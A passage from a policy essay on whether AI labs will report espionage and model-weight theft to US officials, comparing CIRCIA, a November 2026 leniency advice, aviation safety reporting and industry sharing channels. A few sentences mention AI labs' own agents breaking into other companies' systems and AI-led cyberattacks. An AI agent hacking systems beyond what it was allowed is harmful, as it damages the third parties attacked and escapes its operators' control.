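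A company that fails to report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if it doesn't answer adequately, issue a subpoena. If its response to the subpoena suggests a crime or a regulatory violation, CISA may pass that response to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it. Officials can therefore lawfully treat companies that don't report worse than those that do, which is necessary if they want companies to report.

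The protections themselves would probably lower r, the chance of control after a report, only slightly. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the invented 10% figure for r was the risk of a security order that CIRCIA would now prevent. With r at 9%, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 23% to 5 ÷ 26, or about 19%. Silence becomes a little less attractive, but most of the risk that worried the lab remains.

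### The November advice on liability

The Super Intelligence Force met on November 12, 2026, and encouraged regulators to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents for at least 12 months. News reports differ on which companies it meant.

Bloomberg's account, which Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays in Arabic, cites an unnamed official and presents the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The Reuters report carried by CNA separates two topics. It says Emil Michael described progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and that the group discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers to come forward "without fear of legal consequences". Geller, in Cybersecurity Dive, describes the beneficiaries as companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed.

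The published wording supports Geller's reading, since it refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, also quotes the task force as worrying that old standards for regulatory action "may be outdated" because AI has changed the risk. On Geller's reading, an AI lab benefits if somebody uses AI to break into it, but not if its own agents break into another company or a spy gets in by bribing an employee.

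The leniency may also end before espionage is discovered. An intruder who entered a lab on the day of the advice and stayed for 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM break-ins, would be discovered after the 12 months were over, unless officials extended them. Regulators can also ignore the advice, and it doesn't affect state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

Still, the task force conceded that fear of regulators can keep companies from reporting. It said that a wave of strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", only a month after warning AI companies of unspecified consequences if they reported late. The statement is about penalties and doesn't mention companies that fear classified research or a takeover. It is also the officials' judgment about incentives, and they didn't cite any lab that had kept a break-in from them.

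### How aviation got pilots to report

Aviation has the best-known system for persuading people to report their own mistakes. It grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crews.

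The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked roughly like this ever since:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
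2. NASA's analysts may call the person with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the strip as proof of filing.
3. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA later learns of the same violation from another source, the person can show the strip and avoid a fine or suspension.

The protection in the last step applies only if the person filed within 10 days, the violation was unintentional, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those with the person's name attached.

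The system has collected about two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed one. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because better cockpit warnings, radar and training arrived over the same decades. It also can't make anyone act on a warning. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found more than 15,000 cases in existing safety data, over about three years, in which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around that airport.

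Copying the pilots' reporting system for AI labs would have two problems. First, every state intrusion is a crime, so a rule that sends reports of crimes to investigators with names attached would have to distinguish the lab reporting the theft from the thief. Second, removing names protects a pilot because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies could report the theft of a frontier model. With five candidates, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the report mentions a cloud provider that only two of them use, the chance rises to 50%.

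The FAA's voluntary disclosure program for companies is a closer fit. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once, and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The FAA runs the program itself and knows which airline is reporting, but the program works because the airline knows in advance what it will get for reporting and what it will have to do.

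Neither aviation program is meant to prevent new rules. The FAA uses what it learns to change procedures for everyone, and pilots accept that because they want flying to be safer. A lab that fears only penalties could accept the same arrangement, but a lab that fears a security mandate could not.

### Who could run a channel for labs

Pilots were won over to reporting because the recipient had no power to punish them, but the reporting system Emil Michael is designing has no such recipient. Reports would go to an intelligence chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies. The Justice Department's AI task force, which supports the Super Intelligence Force, plans to use its legal tools as a deterrent and press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

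Commerce's AI center would be a more natural choice, because it has no policing role. But it would need a statute barring it from passing names to the White House or to the export-control officials in its own department. A university or a nonprofit contractor would be more independent of the government, though its files would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

Companies can share warnings through industry centers without involving officials. Banks, power companies and others have run these centers since the late 1990s. A member submits a warning, often anonymously, and a label on it limits who may receive it. The leading labs have a similar channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A lab could use it to tell its rivals how a spy got in, which would help when each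 victim is waiting for another to speak first.

But competitors are not always discreet. Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, and a competitor that heard about stolen weights might do the same. Competitors also can't expel a foreign intelligence service from someone else's network or find out where the weights went.

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that opened in 2026, sits somewhere between the two. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client note from Wiley, describes it as a response to AI models that speed up the discovery of software flaws. FDD says the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run it jointly. Because it handles software flaws, a lab could use it to report a flaw that a spy had exploited, but not to report stolen weights. Industry groups say the program is at risk if the 2015 Act lapses.

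### GovAI's proposals, and reporting without a choice

Under a legal duty to report, companies can't lawfully stay silent because they fear government control. The duty doesn't make that control less likely, since officials may learn more about bad security than they otherwise would. A lab can also still influence what it has to report. If the duty begins when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, a company that doesn't look very hard may never reach that belief.

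GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, addresses some of these weaknesses. It is mainly about AI systems that misbehave, but several of its seven recommendations would also help with espionage. Developers would report near misses, which could include an intruder who got close to the weights but failed to copy them. They would also have to preserve specified data, making it harder to delete the logs and then plead ignorance. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents, and developers would have to write plans for fixing their failures, with someone checking that they carried them out. The brief also recommends sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry, which EU law doesn't routinely require.

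A lab that fears government control might find GovAI's trial of safe harbors too small to make up for the rest of the package, since an outside investigator inside the company and an official who checks its repairs are both mild forms of that control. A workable trial would probably have to specify in advance how far the investigators could go, for instance by giving them access to the security logs but no right to see the lab's research.

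### Comparing the designs

The scores below are rough judgments of how well each design keeps a report from leading to each outcome. A 0 means the design makes no real difference, a 1 means it makes the outcome harder, and a 2 means it would usually prevent it. The last column matters because a lab with a foreign intelligence service in its network needs help.

| Design | Security mandate | Classification | Compelled access | Nationalization | Could officials help the lab? |
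|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report under the 2015 Act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Report under CIRCIA, once its rule is in force | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| November advice to regulators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Named report to a body that can't punish or pass on names | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Only with general advice |
| Anonymous report to government | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hardly |
| Industry center without officials | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
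| Mandatory report with no legal protection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Any design that gives the government information gets at most a 1 for the first outcome, because an official who hears about a weakness can always propose a rule against it. CIRCIA gets a 1 for compelled access because a company that reports properly avoids CISA's subpoena. The industry center scores highest because officials don't hear about the intrusion, but if they find out later, the lab will look as though it hid it.

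A combination would work better than any single option in the table. A lab could report to the FBI under its own name, protected by a statute that limited what other agencies could do with the report. A neutral body could share the lessons with other labs without naming the lab that reported.

### Does protection reward carelessness?

Many people want AI companies to face more liability. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes lawmakers and legal experts debating whether to use the main federal hacking law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation against labs whose agents break into other systems. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the head of Kraft Heinz calling for "a much heavier dose of responsibility" among those who create the models, at a conference in early December,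 though he wasn't sure who should pay for AI-led attacks.

The worry applies to theft as well, because a promise of complete immunity would reduce a lab's reason to guard its models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a security upgrade costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the lab $100 million in lost business and $300 million in fines and damages. The upgrade saves an average of $40 million a year, so the lab buys it. With complete immunity from the fines and damages, the saving falls to $10 million and the lab doesn't buy the upgrade.

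Partial protection can avoid this. If a lab that reports promptly pays half the usual fines and damages, the upgrade still saves it $25 million a year and remains worth buying. A lab that hides the theft and gets caught would pay the full amount. Aviation's conditions similarly exclude deliberate violations and repeat offenders and require airlines to fix what went wrong.

This objection applies less to the existing federal statutes than to the November advice, because the statutes protect the report but still allow punishment for careless conduct based on other evidence. Uren thinks the advice makes sense in the short term, because it would be perverse to punish a company for defenses that were adequate a year ago. But he would like a policy that also pushes companies to adapt, for example by giving them more room to experiment with AI in their defenses.

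### Promises that a later government can break

A statute can stop an agency from punishing a company for its report, but a later Congress can change the statute. Congress could classify AI research or nationalize the labs by law, even if it had promised not to the year before. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January and could press for tougher oversight. The old majority's assurances to labs that reported would not bind the new one.

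A president has to obey the protections while they are law, but they limit only what officials may do with the reported information. The president would keep the powers over exports, military purchasing and priority orders. The November 12 advice gives companies even less security, because the task force or a new president could withdraw it quickly.

A contract would be somewhat harder to break. Regulators once promised savings banks certain accounting terms in agreements to rescue failing rivals, and Congress later overrode those terms. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the banks damages. Before handing over the details of an intrusion, a lab could ask for a similar written promise, perhaps that the government would not use the information to seek control of the company. Judges require such promises to be very clear, and the officials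 who signed might not have the authority to make them. If the government broke a valid promise and took control, the lab would be entitled to money but would not regain its independence.
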